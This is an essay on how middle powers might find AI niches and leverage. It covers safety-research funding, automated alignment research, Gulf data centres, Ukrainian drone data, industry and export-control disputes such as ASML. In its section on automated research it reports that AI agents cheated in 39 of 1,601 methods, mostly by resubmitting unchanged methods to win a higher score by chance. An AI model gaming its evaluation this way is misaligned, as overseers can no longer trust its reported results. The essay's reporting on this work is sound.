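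LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", a system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own and could check what other companies' AI agents do. One component proposes explanations and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the mathematical framework for the design that LawZero published in July. Proofs about a design depend on their assumptions, and LawZero has not yet shown that a system without goals can keep up with the agents it is meant to supervise.

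At the hardware prices used earlier to estimate the cost of frontier training, C$300 million (about US$216 million) would pay for nearly three training runs of 10^26 operations. Spending it all on training would leave nothing for salaries or for the experiments that make such a run worthwhile. LawZero could afford to train a large model, but not to keep up with a frontier company.

Singapore has put S$50 million into the university centre that serves as its AI Safety Institute. In 2025 it also brought together researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere to agree on research priorities, known as the Singapore Consensus. The meeting was cheap, and few other countries could have hosted it as easily, but most of the research it called for remains to be done.

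These sums are small compared with what the frontier companies can spend. The Alignment Project's £27 million would cover less than a day of Anthropic's rent for the Colossus cluster, and LawZero's C$300 million would cover about five days. Anthropic uses the cluster for much more than safety, but even 1 per cent of the rent is $150 million a year, about four times the British fund. The companies also see new models first and can experiment on versions they never release.

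### Could AI agents do the research instead?

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that did safety research with little human help. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten known failures in small open models, including deception, flattery and obedience to disguised harmful requests. Five agents at a time worked on the same failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one Nvidia H200 processor, and submitted it for scoring.

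The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

Share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

For example, a method that raised a model's score from 60 to 80 out of 100 closed half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the results from several tests, so a method scored zero overall if there was even one test on which it brought no improvement.

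The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They submitted ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

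The contest favoured the agents because they could learn from each score, while the researchers had only one attempt. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck may explain some of their lead. But when Chen and colleagues gave some agents a researcher's idea to start from, those agents did no better than the ones that chose their own direction. This is stronger evidence than the lead that the agents needed little guidance on this kind of problem.

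An agent cost about $4 an hour, while each researcher was paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, and 150 half-hour training runs would add about $200 at the processor price used earlier. The search, excluding scoring, cost about as much as one researcher's eight-hour day.

This makes it easier for a country to start doing useful safety research, but harder to specialise in it. If the labour costs $4 an hour, anyone can buy it, and the amount of research a country can do depends more on its computing power. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to show up only when AI agents work for days at a time. Each experiment would then take much longer, which would favour whoever has the most processors. An institute outside the United States would also lose its research agents overnight if an American order cut off the model they run on.

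Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment that no middle power could repeat, because it used an unfinished model that only Anthropic had. They had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, the corrected version scored 65 per cent in an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

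The agents still needed people to choose the failures and the tests. They have nothing to work towards if a failure is so new or rare that nobody has built a test for it. They also need supervision, since 39 of their 1,601 methods involved cheating. In most of those cases, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

AI models are worse than experienced safety researchers at judging which research is worth doing. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced safety researchers scored research proposals written by Claude, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one had scored clearly higher. They estimate that another researcher would prefer the higher-scoring proposal 77 per cent of the time. The best AI model, Fable 5, chose it 60 per cent of the time, compared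 with 50 per cent expected by chance.

With so few pairs, the margin of error for a model is about ten percentage points either way. Fable may therefore have done little better than chance, though it was probably worse than the experts. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. Fable scored 69 per cent on 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions. A LessWrong reader of *TASTE* objected that the experts had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which projects would succeed.

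Other tests gave mixed results. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had AI agents propose and rank 415 small experiments. Many were worth running, but the agents' top-ranked experiments weren't shown to be better than the ones they had proposed first. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

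The results are compatible, because *TasteVal* sets the task and measures the outcome, while *TASTE* examines which project deserves support. Human judgement about what to study is still valuable, but a country can't count on it staying scarce for decades, the way ASML's skills have. A doctoral student who starts now will finish in about 2030. A government that wants results sooner would do better to hire a few experienced researchers who can spot new failures and design tests for them, and to give those researchers plenty of computing and AI agents.

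### Who gains from research that everyone can read?

Published safety research is a public good. One developer's use of a method doesn't prevent others from using it, and the country that paid for the research can't exclude foreigners. Suppose a result costs £10 million to produce and is worth £3 million to each of ten countries. Their combined gain after costs is £20 million, but a country that paid for it alone would lose £7 million. If all ten split the cost equally, each would gain £2 million, but a country that left the other nine to pay would gain £3 million.

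Governments therefore tend to spend too little on such research. A joint fund like the Alignment Project is a sensible response, but it still leaves governments tempted to let others pay. BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reported a pledge of C$1 million, about 2 per cent of the fund. LawZero then won one of the grants, which range from £50,000 to £1 million, so Canada may have got its money back from a single award. Other winners work at Yale, MIT and Stanford, though the United States could easily fund them itself.

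The British government's economic case for the fund is that solving alignment would make people trust AI and use it more. That would help Britain, but also every other country that uses AI.

The funding country can keep some benefits for itself, including skilled researchers. AISI has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which is some evidence that safety work attracts talent, though DeepMind is in London and some of its former staff may have changed employer without relocating. The 800 applications to the Alignment Project are weaker evidence, because successful applicants could stay where they were. An institute with its own posts and computers, like Canada's LawZero, is more likely to bring researchers to a country, although many AI researchers and inventions have already left Canada.

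A country can also keep a safety research organisation if it is a non-profit. Shareholders sold DeepMind and Element AI to American companies, but LawZero is a non-profit and has no shareholders, although its researchers can still leave. For-profit safety companies could bring in export income, and the Alignment Project offers to connect researchers with venture capital. However, foreigners could buy those companies too.

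The early knowledge is harder to value. AISI's staff work alongside the researchers they fund, so they can learn of a promising method or a worrying failure before publication. That could help Britain protect its own systems, but the advantage lasts only until the paper comes out. A country's standing in the field may last longer. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which gives Canadian research an audience well beyond Canada.

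### Do frontier companies use the results?

Frontier companies have adopted some British work. Petri, the automated audit that Chen and colleagues used, runs on Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving argued in a 2026 paper that automated research is dangerous where people can't reliably check the answers. Irving is AISI's chief scientist, and Chen and colleagues cite the paper as a reason to begin with measurable failures. In both cases, the British work influenced Anthropic's research rather than a product it sells.

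Frontier companies have so far ignored the more radical advice. Bengio has warned for years against racing to build AI that pursues goals on its own, and LawZero is developing an alternative called Scientist AI. The companies have kept building more capable agents, which are among their most profitable products. They might still use Scientist AI as an extra safeguard, since they wouldn't have to give up agents, but LawZero has to finish it first.

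The Alignment Project made its first grants in February 2026, so it's too early to judge whether companies will use the results. Companies will much more readily adopt a free tool that saves researchers time than a method that makes a model safer but slower or less useful. A government that only funds research can't require anyone to use such a method.

Safety research is also a poor source of leverage over foreign developers. A country would have to threaten to withhold its results, but its own citizens use those developers' models. Withholding a method that prevents the models from deceiving people would therefore hurt the country itself, and AI agents might soon find a similar method anyway.

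A country's safety research can also depend on foreign AI companies. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also support it. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) noted that the new funding came amid questions about digital sovereignty. OpenAI and Anthropic's support for the project did not prevent the White House from asking them in September to withhold new models from AISI.

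## Are data centres, data or industry better niches?

Testing and safety research can give a country some influence but bring in little export income. Some middle powers also have things that AI companies can't easily produce, such as spare electricity, unusual records or factories with skilled workers. The Gulf states are betting on data centres, and Ukraine is betting on footage from its war. Germany, Japan and South Korea already have strong industries that AI could make more valuable.

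### The Gulf's bet on data centres

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus, the largest outside the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says the Emirati company G42 will build the campus and run it with American partners. Only large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers may use the computing power.

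The campus's first stage, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, costs $30 billion. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the cluster's first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, were complete by early December 2026. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* had promised 500 megawatts that year.

In return for its access, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). It must also invest in American data centres at least as large as the ones it builds at home, Fast Company Middle East reports.

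In return, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, according to Reuters sources quoted in TechRepublic's *In ‘Major Milestone,’ US and UAE Team Up*. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* reports that G42 would keep a fifth for its own cloud and data centres. But in November 2025 the US government authorised only 35,000 chips for G42 and the same number for Saudi Arabia's Humain. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute has urged the department to publish these requirements.

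Humain, which belongs to the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, had said earlier the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so the approval covered less than 6 per cent of them. It also has a 500-megawatt project with Elon Musk's xAI. Hancock's *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Humain announced a smaller programme of about 27,000 processors and up to 84 megawatts. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) adds that 50 of those megawatts are for an unnamed American customer.

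The UAE got better terms in July 2026, when its government agencies, G42 and G42's cloud business Core42 became able to receive advanced chips without a licence. But the two companies' approval expires on 6 April 2027, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) requires them to "become U.S. companies" by then to avoid having to reapply, which makes it hard to call either one a national champion.

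Washington also limits whom Gulf data centres can serve. Under the November 2026 rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced American chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold in a technical unit of processing performance, which works out at about 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers above that level have 90 days to get a licence.

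The war with Iran has also put Gulf data centres at risk. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the Stargate UAE site. Sources told Reuters that the UAE now expects to spread the project's later stages across the country, perhaps put some facilities underground, and add air defences. G42 says work is going to plan.

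### What does a host earn?

A host earns much less than the headline investment suggests, because most of the money goes on imported chips. At the chip price in Leicht's budget for a frontier company, a 1-gigawatt site with half a million chips costs $47.5 billion, or about $12 billion a year over four years. At full capacity, the site uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year. At $50 per megawatt-hour, the power company receives $438 million a year, or about 4 per cent of the total annual cost.

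Cheap electricity is therefore a weak selling point. Halving that price would save a tenant about 2 per cent. Connecting a site quickly is worth far more, because half a million chips sitting idle for a year waste about $12 billion. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that grid capacity, permits and political opposition increasingly limit construction in the United States, which gives other countries an opening.

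Data centres need few permanent staff. Even if a 1-gigawatt site employed 1,000 people, each job would require almost $50 million of investment. Tax revenue depends on where the owner books its profits. If the owner of such a site in Norway made $1 billion a year in taxable profit there, the country's 22 per cent corporate tax would bring in $220 million.

Norway is an example of a country with spare power for data centres. In July 2025 OpenAI, the British company Nscale and Norway's Aker announced a 230-megawatt data centre near Narvik that would run on hydropower. It would use about 2 terawatt-hours a year, a little over 1 per cent of what Norway normally generates. Because Aker was a partner in the project, a Norwegian company stood to earn more than rent from it.

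Kenya would find hosting on that scale much harder. In 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion investment there, including a geothermal-powered data centre that could eventually grow to 1 gigawatt. Kenya's peak demand is only about 2.4 gigawatts, so the full site would need a large expansion of the country's power supply. Even the UAE's campus could eventually use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

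A host can also ask for a share of the computing power, which may be worth more to it than the tax. A fifth of 500,000 chips a year would give G42 100,000, enough to run about 1,500 copies of Kimi K3. Most governments would need far fewer copies for sensitive work.

### Who controls a data centre abroad?

CNAS found that a national data centre mostly moves a country's dependence to another layer of American technology. In a separate analysis, CNAS (2026) notes that the host country can decide how to configure AI systems and what rules apply to their use. But even when a local company runs the data centre, the chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure still come from the United States or remain under its control.

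It also matters who operates the site. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined who operates 775 data centres outside the United States, after other researchers had proposed making operators enforce government rules on AI companies. Under that proposal, an American operator in Abu Dhabi could have to apply American rules to its Emirati customers.

Shifting dependence from foreign models to foreign chips still has some value, because a chip ban takes effect more slowly than a model ban. Anthropic disabled Fable within hours, whereas chips already in a locally run data centre would keep working until they wore out or fell too far behind newer ones. A country with its own data centre operators and copies of open-weight models could use that time to negotiate. This protection is weaker in the UAE, where American companies help run the campus.

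Hosts also depend on their customers. AGSI's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* points out that Gulf data centres need tenants to make a profit, but American conditions restrict whom they can serve. It suggests European AI companies as customers and notes that Gulf money is already moving to Europe. For example, the Emirati investor MGX is working with Mistral and France's public investment bank to build up to 3 gigawatts of data centres across France, with priority access for Mistral. In September 2026 the UAE also announced a €40 billion investment package for Germany that includes about 1 gigawatt of data centres.

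These investments suggest that the Gulf's most useful asset may be its money, which it can invest wherever power and customers are available. A host country without that much capital would have to let foreigners own the site and keep most of the profit.

### Why is Ukraine's data hard to replace?

On 12 March 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, offered Ukrainian companies and allied countries the use of millions of drone videos to train AI models. Partners may train on the footage but can't take it away. A centre inside the defence ministry manages it and can change or withdraw a partner's permission.

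*Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that Ukraine has millions of hours of footage of real targets trying to escape, labelled by operators with combat experience. Many drone missions fail because jamming cuts the radio link to the pilot. A drone that could find and follow its target by itself wouldn't need the link, but its vision model must be trained on footage like Ukraine's.

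The United States has surprisingly little usable data of this kind. Its warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, but the navy captures only a tiny part of it. American and Israeli combat footage comes mostly from overhead surveillance and operations against weaker opponents, so it is a poor guide to a war in which both armies use drones heavily.

Ukraine's terms matter as much as the footage. If Ukraine handed over the videos, a partner could copy them once and never come back. Under the current arrangement, a partner that leaves can keep its trained model, but that model gets worse as both armies change their tactics. If footage lost half its training value every six months, it would have a quarter of that value left after a year.

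Steckler and Winter-Levy don't claim that this lets Ukraine dictate terms. Ukraine needs American military support too much to credibly threaten to withhold the data, and synthetic data is improving. The supply of new footage also depends on a war that Ukraine wants to end.

Most countries' data would be easier to replace. An AI company that wants a million chest X-rays can approach dozens of health systems, and it may not need to come back for more, because X-rays stay useful for far longer than data on drone tactics. Developers copied most public text in major languages from the web years ago. Text in smaller languages is scarcer, but fewer customers will pay for a model trained on it.

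Factory data looks more promising. German manufacturers and Japanese precision-engineering firms produce huge amounts of sensor and process data, which Steckler and Winter-Levy think could help train robots. Like Ukraine's data, it is real and constantly renewed. But it belongs to thousands of companies, many of which compete with each other, so no ministry can control access the way Ukraine's does, and a buyer turned down by one company could go to another.

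Few governments have tried to make data their niche. According to CNAS, 5 per cent of the new sovereign AI projects in the first half of 2026 had a data component, while 80 per cent had an infrastructure component. The new projects included a defence data platform in Ukraine and a shipbuilding model in South Korea. Each country has records in its field that are hard to find elsewhere.

### What stays scarce when intelligence is cheap?

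Leicht argues that as AI makes intelligence cheaper, whatever AI can't yet provide becomes more valuable. He therefore advises middle powers to avoid office services, which AI can replace or companies can move abroad, and to concentrate on physical production.

Suppose a company takes 100 days to develop a new pump, 60 for design and paperwork and 40 for building and testing. If AI makes the design and paperwork ten times faster, they take 6 days and the whole process takes 46. Development is then about 2.2 times faster, and building and testing make up 87 per cent of the time.

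Better AI adds little after that. Making the design work a hundred times faster than it was originally would save only another 5.4 days. But a factory that can build and test the pump in 20 days instead of 40 has become much more useful. Before AI, it would have cut the total time by 20 per cent, from 100 days to 80. Now it would cut the total by 43 per cent, from 46 days to 26.

Computer engineers know this result as Amdahl's law. It shows which step takes up the time, but not who gets the profit. If twenty countries can build the pump equally well, competition will keep the price down no matter how important that step is. To profit, a country needs a step that is both slow and hard for others to perform.

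Germany, Japan and South Korea have industries that could serve as niches, including machine tools, robots, precision parts and ships. Leicht thinks such countries should automate their factories further, secure enough energy to expand them quickly, make it easier for firms to use their own data, and buy AI models at market prices. He thinks governments should do this within months and borrow if they have to. He expects voters to support this more readily than a national AI company, since it helps established industries and their workers.

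Leicht also makes the strategic argument that if AI multiplies what an economy can produce, a great power gains more from allies that already produce a lot. China accounts for roughly 28 per cent of world manufacturing and the United States for about 17 per cent. To match China's output without allies, the United States would need AI that multiplied its factories' productivity by about 1.65 times as much as China's AI did. Germany, Japan and South Korea together add about 13 per cent, which would bring the American side to 30 per cent and let it match China without having better AI. This calculation treats all manufacturing as interchangeable, which it isn't, and assumes that the three countries would side with the United States.

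### Could the great powers build the same factories?

Leicht uses comparative advantage to answer the objection that AI will also help the United States and China build these industries at home. Even a country that could make everything more cheaply gains by concentrating on what it does best and importing the rest, especially when an AI race is taking up its money and engineers. Comparative advantage explains why countries trade, but it doesn't guarantee the smaller country a good price, and governments sometimes pay extra to make things at home for security reasons.

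The American experience with drones supports Leicht so far. The Pentagon's Replicator programme aimed to field several thousand drones between 2023 and 2025 but delivered only hundreds. In March 2026 the Ukrainian company SkyFall won the opening phase of an American drone competition by a wide margin, with more than $1 billion in contracts at stake. The United States has the best AI models but still struggled to mass-produce a fairly simple product. Military procurement probably explains much of the shortfall, though, and most of it came before AI agents could do long engineering tasks.

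China is a more serious rival, and it didn't need advanced AI to become one. Chinese factories took 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. Chinese manufacturers supplied 57 per cent of those, up from around 28 per cent over the previous decade. Japanese and German robot makers have already lost much of their largest market. China's Midea also bought Kuka, one of Germany's best-known robot companies, in 2016.

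The United States can also get what it lacks by having allied companies build on American soil. In 2025 South Korea promised to invest $150 billion in American shipbuilding as part of a trade deal, and Taiwan later made a similar promise for chips. Hyundai, which owns the American robot maker Boston Dynamics, also plans a factory in the United States that could make 30,000 robots a year. These deals show that American leaders value South Korea's industrial skills, but each new factory makes the United States less dependent on South Korea itself.

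Amdahl's law applies to building factories too. AI can speed up the design of a plant, but someone still has to pour the concrete, install the machines and train the staff. That delay protects established producers for some years. Capable robots would shorten it by speeding up the physical work that Leicht expects to stay scarce. A country that makes the robots would be in a better position than one that only makes goods robots can learn to produce.

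### How do the three compare?

| | Cost of entry | What could end the advantage | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | $30–50 billion per gigawatt, though tenants may pay much of it | Attacks, a refusal to sell new chips, faster building elsewhere | American chips, licences and customers |
| Data | Low if the country already collects it | Synthetic data, other suppliers, an end to the activity that produces it | Partners with strong models |
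| Industry | Moderate for established producers, very high for newcomers | Chinese competition, relocation to the United States, better robots | Imported AI and export markets |

Hosting data centres is the fastest niche to enter for a country with money and electricity, but other countries with both can enter it just as quickly. The chips need replacing every few years, so the host has to keep Washington's approval. Chatham House describes alignment like the UAE's as a bet that one superpower will stay willing and able to provide access.

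Industry takes the longest to build and is probably the most durable of the three niches for countries that already have it. If the AI boom ended, a data centre might lose its tenants, but a good machine-tool company could still sell machine tools.

Selling industrial data could weaken that position. If a German company lets an American developer train robots on its production data, the robots may learn some of the skills that made the company hard to replace. Ukraine's rule against taking the data away wouldn't prevent this, because the developer would still leave with the trained model. The company would do better to use the data in its own machines, or to demand a share of the robot business in return.

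## When does a niche give a country leverage?

Selling machine tools, memory chips or lithography machines can make a country richer without giving it leverage. A country has leverage only if another government believes it might lose the supply and would rather change a decision than let that happen.

A niche can bring a country a lot of profit but very little leverage, or the reverse. The AI boom has made ASML very profitable, yet the Dutch government has struggled to stop the US government from deciding where ASML may sell. In 2025, by contrast, China disrupted carmakers on three continents by stopping exports from one plant that packages chips worth a few cents each.

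### Where does the power come from?

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that power in a trading relationship depends on how much each side gains from the trade and how long each would need to replace it. In 1938 Germany bought 59 per cent of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied only 1.5 per cent of Germany's imports. Bulgaria would have suffered far more if the trade had stopped, so Germany could ask for favours without threatening anything.

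Harvard's *when global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes how the economists David Yang and Ernest Liu tested his ideas on recent trade data. They measured how much more one country depends on another's exports than the reverse, giving extra weight to goods that are hard to replace. They found that China has outsized power over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy suggests.

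In *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman (1978) criticised his own book for overlooking how the weaker country might respond. The weaker country has a strong reason to find other partners. It may also give the relationship its full attention while the stronger country is busy elsewhere.

Trade figures also leave out power that comes from a position in a network. Farrell and Newman (2019) point out in *Weaponised interdependence* that many global networks run through a few hubs, because new users join the hubs that others already use. SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks, served about 11,000 institutions in 2016. A state that controls such a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

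Having a hub on its territory gives a state leverage only if the state also has legal authority over the hub and institutions able to use that authority. In November 2018 SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks under American pressure, although the EU, where SWIFT has its headquarters, opposed the sanctions. Farrell and Newman thought that only the United States, the EU and increasingly China could benefit much from this kind of power, though other states could cause disruption.

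In the 1980s, Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, distinguished the power to make another state do something from structural power, "the power to decide how things shall be done". In production, structural power means deciding what gets made, who makes it, how, and who profits. A country can make an essential machine and still have little structural power if another country controls the designs, software and licences the machine depends on.

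### A threat in numbers

Suppose a middle power with a niche wants a great power to drop a trade restriction. Dropping it would be worth 25 to the middle power and cost the great power 25. The middle power threatens an embargo that would last until the great power gave in or found another supplier. Finding one would take a year. A year's embargo would cost the middle power 10 in lost sales and the great power 30.

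If neither side had any other option, the threat should work. The great power would rather give up 25 than lose 30, and the middle power would accept a loss of 10 to win 25.

But the great power can retaliate, perhaps with tariffs or by cutting off its AI models, and the middle power would then lose another 40. Carrying out the threat would mean losing 50 in total to gain something worth 25. The great power knows the middle power would be foolish to go ahead, so it ignores the threat, even though the embargo alone would hurt it three times as much as it would hurt the middle power.

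| Situation | Cost to the middle power | Cost to the great power | Does the threat work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retaliation | 10 | 30 | Yes |
| Full retaliation | 50 | 30 | No, the middle power would not carry it out |
| No retaliation, another supplier within two months | Up to 10 | 5 | No, the great power would wait |
| Retaliation, but the middle power has prepared for it | 20 | 30 | Yes |

The table leaves out what retaliation costs the great power itself, which would make it somewhat readier to compromise.

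A threat to cut off supply fails if the great power can switch suppliers quickly, but it may still fail if switching is slow. If the great power needed two years to find another supplier, the embargo would cost it 60, while lost sales and retaliation over the same period would cost the middle power 100. The middle power gains more by reducing its vulnerability to retaliation than by being harder to replace. Stocks of chips, copies of open-weight models and other export markets might cut the damage from retaliation from 40 to 10, as in the last row.

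Governments are also unsure what their opponents will do. If the great power sees a 10 per cent chance of an embargo that would make it lose 30, its expected loss is 3. It might give up 2 to avoid that, but not 25. So a threat can win small concessions, such as a few months' delay, even when few people believe it.

### The Dutch negotiations of 2022 to 2024

In November 2022 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said Washington couldn't simply impose export controls on her country because "the Americans need us too". Dylan tested that belief by interviewing former senior officials from both governments.

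If any niche gives a country leverage, ASML's position in immersion DUV machines should. Estimates of its share of that market range from 90 per cent, according to the Washington think tank AEI, to almost 99 per cent. The United States wanted to stop ASML selling these machines to China, where it had been unable to export EUV machines since 2019.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and urges allies to do the same |
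| January 2023 | President Biden raises the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte, and the governments reach an unpublished deal |
| June 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences for ASML's three most precise immersion models |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands issues licences that let ASML keep shipping to China until January 2024 |
| October 2023 | The United States claims control over two older ASML models going to advanced chip factories |
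| January 2024 | The Netherlands revokes licences for two of the newer models |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands puts its own controls on the older models, and the American claim no longer applies |
| December 2024 | The United States extends its control to ASML machines re-exported from other countries |

Washington used two legal tools to extend its export controls to machines made in the Netherlands. American export law normally covers a foreign product sent to China only if American content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value. In October 2023 the Commerce Department cut that threshold to zero for the older ASML models, so a single American component was enough. The foreign direct product rule, which Commerce used in December 2024, goes further by letting it control goods made abroad with American technology or software, whatever their American content. Few complex machines fall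 outside the rule, because they contain chips and engineers design most chips with American software.

The Dutch seemed to gain in several ways. The first American controls hurt American equipment makers, Lam Research most of all, and a Commerce official called the controls a "down payment" to show allies that Washington would share the cost. The Dutch controls came almost five months after the January deal, and ASML kept shipping after that. It reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023. The American claim over the older models was also useful, since the Dutch could tell Beijing that Washington had forced them.

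Dylan found that most of these gains were smaller than they looked. The United States imposed the October 2022 controls because it expected them to slow Chinese chipmaking, and would not have done so just to please the Dutch. The two governments had agreed the timetable in January 2023. The Dutch revoked licences soon after American officials noticed how many machines ASML was shipping. The volume had surprised the Dutch government too, so it had not been using the shipments as a bargaining tactic.

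American officials had the foreign direct product rule available throughout. One called it a "pistol on the table", and another said "we just chose not to" use it. They said they waited mainly because they worried that allies would redesign their products to avoid American parts, and because the Biden administration wanted to persuade its allies rather than coerce them. None of the former officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation, and several wished they had acted faster.

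ASML's ties to the United States help to explain why. Besides its American EUV licence and its light-source subsidiary in San Diego, the company develops tools for finding defects in San Jose and has its largest research base outside Europe in Connecticut. If the Netherlands had withheld the machines, the United States could have stopped ASML making them, then moved on to finance or defence. Dylan concludes that a middle power has meaningful leverage only if:

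- it controls something that leading powers can't easily replace;
- losing it would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power;
- the middle power can withstand escalation for long enough, both in the same supply chain and elsewhere.

The Netherlands clearly met only the condition about replacement. An embargo would have hurt the United States badly, but it might have destroyed ASML. Taiwan and South Korea would also have trouble withstanding escalation, since both rely on the United States for their defence.

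This is one case, which Dylan researched in a few weeks, and the published account doesn't give the number of interviews. Former officials may not want to admit that a small ally worried them. Their concern for the alliance may also have been partly due to ASML, since an ally that makes essential machines is more valuable.

A bigger problem is that the Dutch never threatened an embargo. The dispute was over some of ASML's sales to one country, and risking the whole company to protect them would have made no sense. The case is good evidence that a great power won't automatically be cautious toward a country that owns a chokepoint, but much weaker evidence about what the Netherlands could achieve if it faced a loss large enough to justify a threat.

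### Is the MATCH Act a better test?

The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give allies 150 days to align their export controls with American ones, as EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026) reports. If they refused, the United States would itself restrict their companies' equipment. The bill also covers servicing of immersion machines already in China. The concern, according to CNAS's *Dutch Export Controls Don’t Go Far Enough on China* (2026), is that Chinese companies have reportedly upgraded older ASML machines to make 7 nm chips, while ASML still sells and services equipment in China.

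The Dutch response has been much sharper than in 2022. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML could lose its entire China business (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He is working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passes, he will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill would undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*).

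If Congress drops or weakens the bill, that will be some evidence of leverage, though American equipment makers and diplomats may also have influenced the decision. The Dutch also have to consider China, which might respond to tighter controls by withholding rare earths, as Farrell notes in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (2026). A middle power that holds a chokepoint can therefore face retaliation from one great power for refusing a request and from the other for granting it.

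### Three disputes in which governments did cut supplies

#### Japan and South Korea, 2019

In July 2019 Japan tightened export licensing for three chipmaking materials that South Korea bought from it: photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide. The Japanese government cited security, but it was also angry that South Korean courts had ordered Japanese companies to compensate people forced to work for them before 1945.

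South Korea did not give way at first, and its chipmakers kept their factories running. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) describes how the country built up its own suppliers. By January 2020, the South Korean company Soulbrain could make very pure hydrogen fluoride in volume. South Korea's imports of the chemical from Japan fell from about $67 million in 2018 to $9 million in 2020. Dongjin Semichem's substitute for Japan's advanced photoresist took almost two years longer. A consumer boycott also wiped out nearly all of Japan's beer exports to South Korea for a time.

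Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, days after a new South Korean president proposed paying the victims from a Korean fund. South Korea eventually yielded on the original dispute, but it took nearly four years and happened mainly because its new government wanted closer ties with Japan. Japanese companies never recovered much of the hydrogen fluoride business.

#### China and the Netherlands, 2025

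Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes simple chips for cars and appliances. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took the power to block its major decisions because it feared the owner was moving technology and production out of Europe. Four days later China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70 per cent of the company's chips.

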